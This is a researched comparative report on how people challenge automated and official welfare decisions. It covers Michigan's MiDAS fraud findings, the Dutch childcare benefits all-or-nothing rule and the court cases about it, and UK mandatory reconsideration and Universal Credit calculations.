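The agency re-examined its fraud findings under pressure from a lawsuit, federal officials and Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. It overturned 93% of the first 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Sixth Circuit later quoted that figure as the system's error rate and credited the review to the Auditor General, although the agency had carried it out. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gave a fuller count, covering every case from the period that the person had not appealed.

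| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

No human took part in 64% of these fraud findings. Investigators' findings were reversed less often than the program's, but a 44% reversal rate is still very poor for accusations of fraud. One likely reason is that staff could apply the same logic trees by hand. In three of the five *Cahoo* cases, the agency's witnesses said that examiners took part, but in the judge's view the rules compelled the result either way.

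A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The state said that most reversals involved people who had been overpaid without intending fraud, and that others involved quarterly wages the person had not earned in the weeks of the claim. Averaging had seemed more important that spring, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency linked it to 72% of the reversals made so far among cases that staff had handled (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, May 2017).

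Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if claimants had won all of them, the re-examination would have corrected almost nine times as many findings. The state did not say how those appeals ended. It reported that judges reversed or modified 41% of all agency decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure includes disputes unrelated to fraud and covers a period mostly after the automated findings stopped. State auditors had calculated that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015, so even people who met the deadline had to wait.

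The re-examination was a systemic correction, since it reached people who had never complained, but it came late. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). A refund does not make up for a bankruptcy or a lost home, and some of the people affected sued for damages.

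### Whether an appeal right makes up for missing notice

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested online within the deadline. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was still unresolved. In practice, even a timely appeal did not stop the agency from collecting. Bauserman sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and afterwards returned the money.

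The agency argued that Bauserman and Broe could not claim damages because the unemployment statute already gave them an appeal. Four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). An appeal under the statute is about whether someone was entitled to benefits. The plaintiffs complained that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard, and administrative bodies cannot decide constitutional questions or compensate people for the consequences of a seizure. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test and found no such right in this case. The majority took the allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and sent the case back to a lower court.

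An earlier ruling in the same case, in 2019, concerned time limits. The agency argued that the six-month period for suing began when it issued its decisions. The justices held that it began when the state first took the person's property, so Bauserman's and Broe's claims were on time, but a third plaintiff's was still too late.

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that a later appeal could not make up for the lack of notice and a hearing if the state cut off benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found in the same case that the forms had not properly informed people of the fraud accusations. The determination notices described the overpayment well enough, but in the judge's view they came too late, because the agency had already made its decision and demanded repayment.

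The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The evidence by then showed that the remaining claimants were no longer receiving benefits when the agency accused them. They lost money months or years later, after the agency had issued notices and 30 days had passed. The court held that the two remaining supervisors had immunity from the claim because no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, or whether the notices reached people, an issue the trial judge had already removed from the part of the case under appeal. The ruling therefore gives agencies little support for relying on appeal rights that people did not know they had.

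The trial judge had also refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected. Claims against two contractors were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled.

### What changed, and what auditors found next

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and left those decisions to trained staff. A federal settlement in 2017 made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The settlement also required the agency to suspend collection and review its earlier findings. Later legislation prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's director lost her post in January 2017 and that the state began rewriting its letters to claimants and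 employers.

The agency's communication improved slowly. In April 2016 state auditors wrote that it needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The auditors later examined 311,186 calls from 2018 and 2019 and still found faults in how the agency handled them, as Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reported.

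MiDAS stayed in use, with officials verifying its fraud findings, and auditors later found errors that favoured claimants. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported an audit's finding that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, partly because it had programmed its fraud software incorrectly. The agency also paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Claimants' appeals could hardly have exposed these mistakes, because claimants have no reason to contest a penalty that is too low. The agency replied in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it had dealt with the problems and would replace the old system.

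### When nobody answers

An agency needs some rule for people who do not reply, or anyone could keep an overpayment by ignoring its letters. Michigan's rule went well beyond that by also treating silence as grounds for a fraud penalty. Wage records for the right weeks can show that a person received too much, whether or not she responds, but not why she misreported her income. Silence from someone who closed her claim a year earlier is almost no evidence of her intent. The agency could have let an unanswered questionnaire settle the overpayment and required an official to find evidence of intent before adding a penalty. Most of the reversals involved overpayments without intent, so this change alone might have prevented a large share of the false accusations.

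Choosing to be contacted through an online account makes sense while someone is claiming every fortnight, but the agency should not rely on that choice to reach her a year after her last payment. A paper letter would then cost very little next to a $28,380 penalty, and if it came back, the agency would know that it had not given notice. CSG's suggestions for the questionnaire would have filled most of the gaps in its wording, because people have a reason to answer when they see the word "fraud", the sum at stake and the consequences of not replying.

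The appeal deadline is a harder problem because agencies want decisions to become final, and an unlimited right to appeal late would keep every old case open. The Michigan Supreme Court's approach to lawsuits suggests a compromise that would let someone who had no notice appeal within 30 days of the first seizure of their money. Broe, Davison and Pak all appealed late and eventually won.

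## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: when the courts failed as well

Unlike most people accused by Michigan's system, many Dutch parents got as far as a judge, and some lost at the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court. The tax authority had demanded that they repay a whole year or several years of childcare benefit, in some cases because a small part of their childcare payments was unproven. From 2011 until October 2019 the Raad van State accepted the rule behind these demands. The tax authority could therefore point to a court that agreed with it, whereas the department in Robodebt ignored tribunal members who had interpreted the law correctly.

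### How a small gap became a full repayment

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of working parents' childcare costs, with a larger share for lower incomes. The benefits office of the tax authority, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, pays the money in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents pay the rest, called their own contribution, and must be able to prove what they paid. In 2019 the office paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents, according to the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the court's report on its own part in the affair.

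The office checked little before paying and began systematic checks only after 2009. Until 2012 it usually paid the parents, who had to pass the money on to a childminder or nursery. Many parents kept no records. The office sent repayment demands for the years 2005 to 2009 as late as 2014. These sometimes covered several years at once and could reach tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the ones that scored high. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The office also investigated whole groups, such as the parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The model selected applications for checking but didn't establish that anyone owed money, and most of the financial damage came from the rule that officials then applied.

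The legislation did not say what should happen if a parent could account for only part of the costs. The office held that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of them was entitled to nothing. The finance ministry replaced this "all or nothing" rule with a decree, the *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), which illustrates the difference with an example. A nursery invoices €10,000 for the year. The parent gets an advance of €9,000, so her own contribution is €1,000, but she pays the nursery only €9,500.

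| | All or nothing | Rule since October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the nursery | €9,500 | €9,500 |
| Advance received | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| Final benefit | €0 | €8,550 (90% of €9,500) |
| To repay | €9,000 | €450 |

Under the old rule, a €500 gap cost her eighteen times that amount, and she still owed the nursery the €500. Under the new rule, she gets no benefit for that last €500 if she pays the nursery too late for the payment to count. Payments count until 1 March of the following year, or later under a written payment plan.

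The actual shortfalls varied widely. The Raad van State lists one family that could not account for €58,400 out of €60,000 and another that fell short by €190 out of €17,061, although it notes that a fuller discussion elsewhere qualifies the second example.

### What happened to objections

The General Administrative Law Act governs internal review in the Netherlands, which is called *bezwaar*, or objection. A person normally has six weeks to file an objection with the body that made the decision, and must do so before going to court. The agency has to let her see the file and offer her a hearing, with a few exceptions, such as when the objection is plainly unfounded. It must then reconsider the whole decision, including whether a different one would be better. The decision normally stays in effect while the objection is pending.

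The objection procedure is, on paper, one of the more generous forms of internal review. The Dutch administrative courts normally offer only judicial review, so the objection was the only stage where someone was supposed to work out from scratch what the parents were due.

The Raad van State found that the benefits office had made little or no use of objections to correct errors or look at individual circumstances, and that it rarely held hearings. In March 2017 the office's own legal coordinator, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo about some 300 parents whose benefit it had stopped on the wrong legal ground and without proper reasons. The office had left their objections untouched for two years. She advised it to concede and offer compensation, but the tax authority did not act on her memo.

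Parents also had trouble finding out what they were arguing against. In a debate in the 2018–2019 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt described the typical experience. A parent receives a letter saying the benefit will stop, gets no explanation by telephone, and months later has to send in evidence without being told which evidence. Parents who don't know which payment is in doubt will probably send the wrong papers.

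For each year of benefit, the agency issued separate decisions on the advance, the final amount, the repayment and the payment plan, and a parent had to contest each one separately or lose the right to challenge it. The state subsidised a lawyer for court appeals but not for objections. Courts dismissed many appeals without considering their substance because the parent had paid the court fee late or had not filed her grounds in time.

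An agency must give the court every document that bears on the case, but outside investigators later found that the benefits office had held some back. The court reported no sign of this in the appeals it heard, but a judge can't easily notice a missing document. Parents and their lawyers also said that papers they had submitted were not in the file, and in a number of cases the court let them send in more. When a claim depended on proof of payment, a parent could lose a year's benefit because of a lost receipt.

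### Why the court agreed with the agency

The order in which cases reached the court mattered a good deal. It had decided only 22 childcare benefit cases by the end of 2010. Its first rulings on the all-or-nothing rule, in 2011 and 2012, concerned parents who could prove no payments or almost none. Some cases involved fraud, including by childminding agencies that had obtained parents' login details and applied in their names. The judges accepted the office's interpretation of the rule with little explanation, and it then applied to everyone.

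The judges did have reasons. The legislation required parents to account for the money and to contribute themselves, and parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, although the Raad van State's own advisory division had warned at the time that a mass benefit scheme needed one. Politicians kept demanding a tougher approach to benefit fraud. The office also argued that if it reclaimed only the unpaid contribution, parents who were unlikely to be caught would have no reason to pay it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify taking back the whole benefit, because a modest fine would have addressed it.

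From late 2012 the court regularly heard cases from parents who had proved part of their costs, and by 2015 the unproved part was often small. By then it had held that the law left no choice, which ruled out applying the principle of proportionality, the ordinary Dutch rule that a decision must not harm a person out of proportion to its purpose. The court later described this as a legal trap of its own making. Its president, Van Ettekoven (2021), acknowledged that the judges had treated the law as mandatory and had been too strict for too long.

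The district court in Rotterdam, by contrast, reduced benefits in proportion to the gap and wrote to the Raad van State to explain why. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Raad van State never answered it or addressed its arguments in rulings. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) reports that only a small minority of district judges, mostly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line. Most saw little room to do so, even when they thought the result was disproportionate.

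Judges and staff lawyers at the Raad van State debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some said afterwards that colleagues stressed the uniformity of the law so heavily that it was hard to voice discontent with particular outcomes. More than sixty judges sat on childcare benefit cases over the years, so a few stubborn individuals can't explain the result.

The court's independence from the agency didn't help much, because it still relied on the agency for so much, starting with the interpretation of the law. Dutch judges examine fines closely and will replace the agency's figure with their own, and from 2015 the Raad van State also became stricter about matters such as gas extraction and the closure of homes. Losing €9,000 over a missing €500 feels like a fine, but the law treated it as a correction of the benefit, and the court accepted the agency's interpretation. In 2019 officials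 in turn relied on the court when they advised against looking for more room in the law to compensate one group of parents, partly because its rulings had left so little.

The judges also saw only part of each family's situation, because a case was usually about the decisions for a particular year, and disputes about how the office collected the money belonged to the civil courts. In July 2018 the Raad van State ruled that reclaiming the benefit from a mother of two did not interfere with her right to family life, a decision that Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik (2019) annotated. When the court talked to parents for its report, it heard how badly the demands had damaged their families.

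The judges relied on the office's account of the consequences for parents. Whenever they asked at a hearing, its representatives replied that parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could pay in 24 affordable monthly instalments, and that the office would not collect the rest. But the office ignored some of parents' other debts when it calculated what they could afford, so even parents with a payment plan could face forced collection. Parties normally had five minutes to speak at the start of a hearing, and some parents felt they had not been able to tell their story.

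The risk model never came up on appeal, because parents could hardly have complained about risk profiles or the use of nationality without knowing about them. A court that rules on the grounds raised before it will miss whatever the agency has hidden from both it and the parents.

From 2015 the judges increasingly steered parties towards a settlement. About a hundred cases ended this way, roughly 10% of those in which the office had set the benefit at zero. Parents got a tolerable result, but the office kept applying its rule to everybody else, much as in Robodebt. Some judges often encouraged settlements and others never did, nobody kept a record, and the district courts didn't know about the settlements. The court later accepted that they had probably stopped it from changing the rule.

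It did correct the office on other points. In 2016 it set a five-year limit on how far back the office could reclaim money. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that the office had acted unlawfully when it abruptly stopped payments to a parent in the Eindhoven investigation, and it soon ruled the same way in similar cases. These parents had lost both their objections and their first appeals, so a second independent review was worth having. But the national ombudsman counted 232 families in the Eindhoven group, and only a few had pursued a second appeal.

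### October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned its all-or-nothing approach in two rulings. The first required the office to consider proportionality when it set the benefit, so that a parent who had paid part of the costs would normally keep part of the money. The second, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) discuss, required the office to also weigh the parent's interests when it decided how much to reclaim. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant articles, but the judges now interpreted them differently. They said they had learned how serious the consequences were from the accumulating cases and from reports by the ombudsman and a government advisory council.

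Most legal scholars who have since written about the old reading think it was wrong, though a minority defend it. Somewhat awkwardly for the majority, the court heard no criticism from legal scholars before October 2019.

The court also let parents who had lost under the old rule ask the office to revise their benefit. Even under the new rule, one family in the October cases would have had to repay about half of the €15,937 it had received for 2015, because it could not account for €8,016. In September 2020 the court also refused to make exceptions to the statute's eligibility conditions (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2021).

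In its 2021 report the court apologised and accepted that it could and should have changed course earlier. It resolved to question agencies' information more critically, investigate facts itself when the parties are unequal, and keep a record of settlements. It still maintained that full repayment was appropriate for parents who could prove nothing. I'd put less weight on that conclusion than on the others, since childminding agencies had cheated some of those parents, and other parents' papers may have gone missing in the office's files. The outside committee that supervised the work had pressed the court to examine whether its culture had delayed the change, and cautioned that the interviews had given no clear answer.

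### The AERIUS ruling

In May 2017, while it was still upholding the all-or-nothing approach, the same court set a demanding standard for another computer system. Authorities granting permits relied on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a larger cattle farm, will deposit on protected nature. An environmental foundation, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged several decisions by the province of Noord-Brabant (Raad van State, 2017).

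The court held that the choices, data and assumptions in the software must be open to the people affected. Otherwise an opponent would have to challenge a figure without knowing how the software had calculated it, and the judge could not test it either. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal writers had overlooked this part of the ruling.

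The principle would have helped the parents only partly. The foundation knew that AERIUS had produced the numbers, whereas the parents had no idea that a score had singled them out. They would first have needed a notice that mentioned the model. French law, for example, requires such a notice for decisions based on an algorithm. Disclosure might then have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which was never secret.

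### Compensation and new law

In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") blamed the courts as well as the government and parliament. The government resigned the following month. It had already promised €30,000 to each parent the benefits office had wronged, and parents with larger losses could ask for more. The flat sum spares parents from having to produce papers they couldn't produce the first time. It also pays some far more than they lost, while those with the most complicated losses wait for an individual assessment.

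In September 2021 the advisory division of the Raad van State (2021) gave its opinion on the bill that put the scheme into law. When the government later wanted to extend the scheme to more groups, the Raad van State recognised the aim but warned that the broad, generous design was creating more unequal results and legal weaknesses. It also questioned whether the office could carry out the plan without further delays.

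Parliament also added the missing safeguards to the benefits legislation, including a duty to weigh interests and a hardship clause for childcare benefit. Wider reform has been slower. On 2 July 2026 the lower house adopted a bill on enforcement in social security, which the senate considers next (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The bill would write the case law on proportionality into statute. In *Motie van de leden Ceder en Neijenhuis* (2026), two MPs asked the government to check, within two years of the law taking effect, whether agencies are willing to test proportionality without waiting for an objection, which would matter most to people like the parents who never objected.

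The larger reform is a bill to strengthen the General Administrative Law Act. Another parliamentary inquiry had recommended redesigning the act around the people it affects, with more personal contact, and MPs added a right to make mistakes. After agencies and others had commented on whether the bill was workable, the interior minister told parliament on 23 June 2026 that the government would revise important parts of it and introduce it in stages (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). Until it passes, the objection procedure that failed these parents will operate under largely the same general rules.

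## United Kingdom: internal review before a tribunal appeal, and instead of one

Dutch parents had to object to the benefits office before a court would hear them, and the office rarely used objections to correct its mistakes. Britain has had a similar compulsory first step for benefits since 2013. Someone who disagrees with a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must ask it for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, before she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The Immigration Act 2014 went further, removing the right of appeal from many people refused permission to work or study and leaving them with an internal review by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

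Most official figures on both routes concern decisions made by humans, such as DWP case managers deciding who gets disability benefits and Home Office caseworkers refusing visas. The main exception is Universal Credit, the benefit for working-age people on low incomes, because a computer calculates the monthly payment. But its published totals combine disputes about the computer's calculations with disputes about officials' judgements, such as whether someone is too ill to work.

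### Reconsideration of benefits

A claimant normally has a month to ask for reconsideration. Another official reviews the decision, can change any part of it, and sends a notice of the result, which the claimant needs in order to appeal. Before 2013, claimants could appeal immediately, and DWP reconsidered its decision when the appeal arrived. Ministers made reconsideration a separate step so that disputes would end sooner and fewer would need a tribunal, but they didn't give DWP a deadline for it.

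In August 2026 an MP asked what DWP knew about the effect of delays on claimants' finances and mental health. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), cited no assessment. The minister, Stephen Timms, described reconsideration as a chance to challenge a decision and supply more information, and said DWP was assigning more staff to it. He also said that successful claimants usually receive payments backdated to their claim. Backdated payments help, but they arrive too late to cover rent due during the wait.

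Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of a disability. The waiting times below come from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) and a December 2026 answer published by UK Parliament. The appeal figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

| Benefit | Who decides | Median wait for reconsideration | Appeals won at a hearing, April–June 2026 |
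|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Official | 43 days for new claims (April 2026) | 67% |
| Disability Living Allowance, mainly for children | Official | 72 days for children (October 2026) | 59% |
| Universal Credit | Computer calculates, officials judge | 53 days (July 2026) | 45% |

DWP cleared 91,000 PIP reconsiderations in the three months to April 2026 and changed the award in 26% of them. The median wait for new claims had been 79 days in the previous quarter. DWP has cleared more of these cases than it has received since October 2025, when it also had more decision-makers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Universal Credit had 61,000 reconsideration requests outstanding at the end of October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2025)).

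Faster reconsideration seems to have moved part of the queue to the tribunal. The tribunal received 46,000 benefit and child support appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and PIP appeals rose by 52%. It decided or closed 31,000 cases in the same period, and 129,000 were open at the end of June, although a data fault may have inflated that total by about 5,000. The average case was 37 weeks old when it ended, so a typical PIP claimant who wins at the tribunal has waited most of a year, counting both stages.

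In 2017 DWP disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that one of its performance measures expected staff to uphold 80% of original decisions at reconsideration. This gave staff an incentive to uphold decisions without reviewing them carefully. DWP later dropped the measure.

### What happens to 1,000 refusals

DWP tracks PIP decisions from the assessment to the tribunal, so it is possible to estimate how many claimants drop out along the way. Between January 2021 and December 2025, officials made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment, and 46% of them were refusals. Claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations of these decisions. DWP doesn't say in this series how many requests came from people it had refused and how many from people who thought their award was too low.

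The table counts every request as coming from someone whom DWP had refused, so its figures are maximums for refusals up to March 2026, when the count stopped. They will rise a little as pending cases finish.

| Stage | Out of 1,000 refusals, at most about |
|---|---|
| Ask for reconsideration | 430 |
| Get a changed award at reconsideration | 70 |
| Appeal to the tribunal | 145 |
| Get a better decision from DWP before the hearing | 30 |
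| Win at the hearing | 65 |

At least 570 of the 1,000 never ask for a reconsideration. Of the roughly 360 whose reconsideration fails, about 215 do not appeal. About 165 end up with a better result, more than half of them only because they appealed.

Nobody knows how many of the people who stopped after internal review should have gone on to a tribunal. Some will have read the reasons and accepted them, which is what a good internal review should achieve. Others were ill, had no adviser or could not face another form. DWP's figures do not distinguish between these groups.

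### Why the tribunal's success rate isn't an error rate

Claimants won 65% of the hearings that followed these initial PIP decisions. Toth, in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules*, gives a rate of 74% for PIP appeals and reports campaigners' view that it points to a serious problem in DWP's decision-making. There may well be one, but these rates cover only claimants who appealed, so they don't show what share of all refusals are wrong.

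The people who reach a hearing are a small and unusual group. They have persisted through two stages, and advisers tend to put their time into strong cases. DWP has also conceded some appeals before the hearing, which probably removes some of the clearest mistakes and lowers claimants' success rate at hearings. In award reviews, where DWP looks again at people who already receive PIP, claimants won 80% of hearings, but the tribunal overturned only 1% of all review decisions.

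New evidence can also change the outcome. The tribunal has to consider the claimant's circumstances at the date of the original decision, but it can accept new proof of what they were. A consultant's letter might persuade it that a refusal was wrong even though the official made a sensible decision on the papers available. In 2019 DWP staff began contacting PIP claimants to collect further evidence during reconsideration, and the share of awards changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The mix of cases may also have shifted, but contacting claimants seems to have made a considerable difference.

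A hearing can also reveal what a form missed, for example that a claimant who said she could cook burns the food unless someone reminds her. In Northern Ireland, which has its own tribunal, Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* found that 58.2% of oral appeals succeeded in 2025–26, and that appellants did better with an oral hearing than without one. Part of that difference must come from which appellants choose to attend.

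Tribunals also make mistakes. In the case Toth describes, a panel refused to count phone alarms and a smart speaker as aids for a lecturer with autism and ADHD, because people without disabilities use them too. A judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, held that this was the wrong test and sent the case back.

DWP's own summary could be misread in the opposite way. In it, DWP reports that 3% of initial decisions "were overturned" at a hearing. That is true, but treating 3% as the error rate assumes DWP was right in every case where the claimant gave up. The real error rate lies somewhere between these figures, and finding it would require deciding a random sample of cases again, with the claimants present. Michigan has come closer to doing this than Britain has. It re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 85% of those its computer had made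 alone.

### Connor and the cost of waiting

A compulsory first step does most harm when payments stop while the person waits. Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is a benefit for people whose illness limits their work. Some claimants whom DWP found fit for work could receive ESA while they appealed to the tribunal, but not during the reconsideration they had to request first. Michael Connor, a law graduate who represented himself, waited 18 weeks for his reconsideration, according to Benefits and Work, a website for claimants whose readers helped to pay for his case.

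Connor argued that the rule blocked his access to an independent tribunal, and Justice Swift agreed in the High Court case *R (Connor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020). The right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes access to a court, and any restriction must have a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Settling disputes early is a legitimate aim, but DWP had no time limit for finishing a reconsideration, so it could postpone both the appeal and the payments that came with it. Doughty Street Chambers' *Unfit for work* (2020) summarises the ruling as finding an unjustified hindrance to the claimant's rights.

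*ESA pending appeal without mandatory reconsideration*, by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that specialises in benefits law, explains that many people without income during reconsideration claimed Universal Credit instead, which permanently ended their income-related ESA. They could not return to it even if they won their dispute.

DWP did not appeal. A ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament says that claimants entitled to ESA pending appeal would no longer need a reconsideration first. The ruling covered only that group, according to Disability Rights UK's *High Court rules mandatory reconsideration requirement for ESA claimants unlawful*. Reconsideration remained compulsory for Universal Credit and PIP, which have no equivalent payment during an appeal, and the exempt group has shrunk as the government has moved people from income-related ESA to Universal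 Credit. Connor's argument seems to apply equally to someone refused Universal Credit outright, but his case was so clear because he had an interim payment to lose, and that person has none.

Scotland also requires internal review before an appeal, but gives claimants more protection. Its social security agency, which has replaced PIP there with Adult Disability Payment, calls the review a redetermination and has 56 days to complete it. If the agency misses the deadline, the claimant can go to the tribunal. If it cuts or stops an existing award, the claimant can also ask for short-term assistance while challenging the decision. The agency can still correct mistakes cheaply before an appeal, but it has less to gain from delay.

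### Universal Credit and the monthly calculation

Since 1998, British law has allowed a computer for which an official is responsible to make social security decisions. Universal Credit therefore avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where an Australian court found that there was no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. Claimants can challenge a payment through reconsideration and appeal, whether or not they can also use the data-protection right to human intervention.

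The program starts with a maximum amount for the household, which can include money for rent, children or disability. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that begins on a fixed date. Employers report wages to the tax authority whenever they pay them, and Rosie Mears's *You reap what you code* describes how DWP's system collects those figures automatically. Parents and people with limited capacity for work can earn up to a set sum, the work allowance, before the benefit falls. Above that, each extra pound of take-home pay reduces the benefit by 55 pence.

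Suppose Ruth, a single mother, has a maximum award of £1,300 and a work allowance of £400. She takes home £1,200 a month, normally paid on the last day, and her assessment periods begin on the 30th. In 2024 her May wages arrive on Friday 31 May. Her June wages arrive on Friday 28 June, because the last day of June is a Sunday. Both payments fall in the period from 30 May to 29 June. The next period has no wages, because her July wages arrive on the 31st.

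| | Two ordinary periods | Two paydays, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Wages counted | £1,200 and £1,200 | £2,400 and £0 |
| Reduction | £440 and £440 | £1,100 and £0 |
| Universal Credit | £860 and £860 | £200 and £1,300 |
| Total | £1,720 | £1,500 |

Ruth has earned the same as usual and loses £220, because she can use her work allowance only once. She also has to get through a month on £200 of benefit. The data and arithmetic are correct, so an official who checked only those would confirm the payment.

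Four single mothers in this position took DWP to court, led by Danielle Johnson, who was losing about £500 a year. The High Court held in 2019 that DWP had misread its own regulations. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed about the wording but still ruled for the women. DWP had defended a clear rule that suited an automated system, and had warned that the program would be difficult to change. Lady Justice Rose found it irrational to refuse an exception for this problem. Claimants very rarely succeed in proving irrationality. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that DWP could move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period.

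Unlike the individual wins at Australia's tribunal, this correction changed the rule for everyone paid monthly. It took about two and a half years of litigation, and it was narrow. In 2021 the same court rejected a claim from Sharon Pantellerisco, whose employer paid her every four weeks. In most assessment periods her counted earnings fell just below the level that would have exempted her from the cap on total benefits, although she worked enough hours over a year. The judges thought the government could rationally prefer a simple rule, even if it was harsh in borderline cases.

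### A challenge that DWP called policy

Reconsideration can also keep a dispute about a calculation from reaching the tribunal. In April 2024 a claimant known as AP received £577.99 towards his rent. His landlord charged £168.02 a week with four rent-free weeks a year, so DWP multiplied the weekly rent by 48, divided by 12, and deducted an amount for a spare bedroom. AP pointed out that the regulations also provide for rent already known as a monthly amount, and argued that DWP had used the wrong paragraph.

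DWP told AP in his online journal, the message page of his account, that it could not register a reconsideration because the method was "policy". It later explained that it converts weekly rent using 52 weeks, even in a year with 53 rent days, and suggested that he complain to ministers or ask his council for extra help. (Universal Credit averages rent over the year in this way, but not wages.) AP quoted the regulation in reply, and he and the staff repeated their positions for a month.

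AP appealed without a reconsideration notice, and the First-tier Tribunal struck out his case because he had not completed the first step, though it accepted that this was not his fault. Judge Wikeley reinstated the appeal in the Upper Tribunal case *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025). He held that the law requires only that DWP has considered whether to revise its decision, and that telling AP it could not change the sum was enough. He also held that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered waiving the requirement for a notice. By then DWP's representative agreed with AP on both points.

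The judge left the rent dispute for a new panel to decide. AP had needed more than a year to establish that he could raise the dispute at all, and he was unusually well equipped, since he could find the regulation and name the paragraph. Most people who are told that a figure is government policy would probably not challenge it, so their cases would never appear among DWP's reconsiderations.

The ruling drew on an earlier one, the Upper Tribunal's *R(CJ) and SG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2017), about two people with mental health and other problems who had asked for reconsideration late. DWP had refused to look at their cases and argued that their only remaining option was judicial review. The judges held that both claimants could appeal to the tribunal. Together, the two rulings stop DWP from blocking an appeal by refusing to reconsider, but DWP can still take months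 to reconsider a decision.

### What claimants can see

Claimants deal with Universal Credit mostly through an online account, so their ability to challenge a decision depends partly on what appears there. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), from CPAG's three-year study of the system, found that claimants received decisions online without adequate reasons or proper information about how to appeal. New Start's *Digital Universal Credit system denying claimants support, research shows* reports that, as a result, people went without money they were due and lacked the information they needed to dispute the decisions.

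When DWP changes an award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2024) notes that this gives a false account of what DWP has paid. A claimant who wants to object has to work out what changed from memory or a screenshot, if she took one.

The same article quotes a case in which the program used information only to the claimant's disadvantage. Someone who looks after a disabled person may receive Carer's Allowance, a separate benefit, which DWP deducts from Universal Credit as income. The carer should usually also get an extra amount of Universal Credit, called the carer element. The program made the deduction automatically but did not add the element, because the claimant had not separately told DWP that she was a carer. Her statement would list the correct deduction but would not mention the missing element, so she would have to know that it existed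 to ask for reconsideration.

Disability Rights UK lists CPAG's remedies, which include keeping both versions of a statement, explaining decisions properly in letters, and publishing the system's source code. CPAG regards the secrecy of the code as a breach of the rule of law (*You Reap What You Code*, 2023). Better letters would help far more people than published code, because few claimants would read the code. But an adviser who could read it might spot something like the carer problem before anyone lost money.

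DWP has fixed some faults that CPAG reported. For example, when a tenant's partner or flatmate left without coming off the lease, the system treated the remaining tenant as owing only their own share of the rent, and DWP introduced a workaround. CPAG's *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021) notes that problems needing larger changes to the computer system were still waiting to be fixed, much as Johnson's had.

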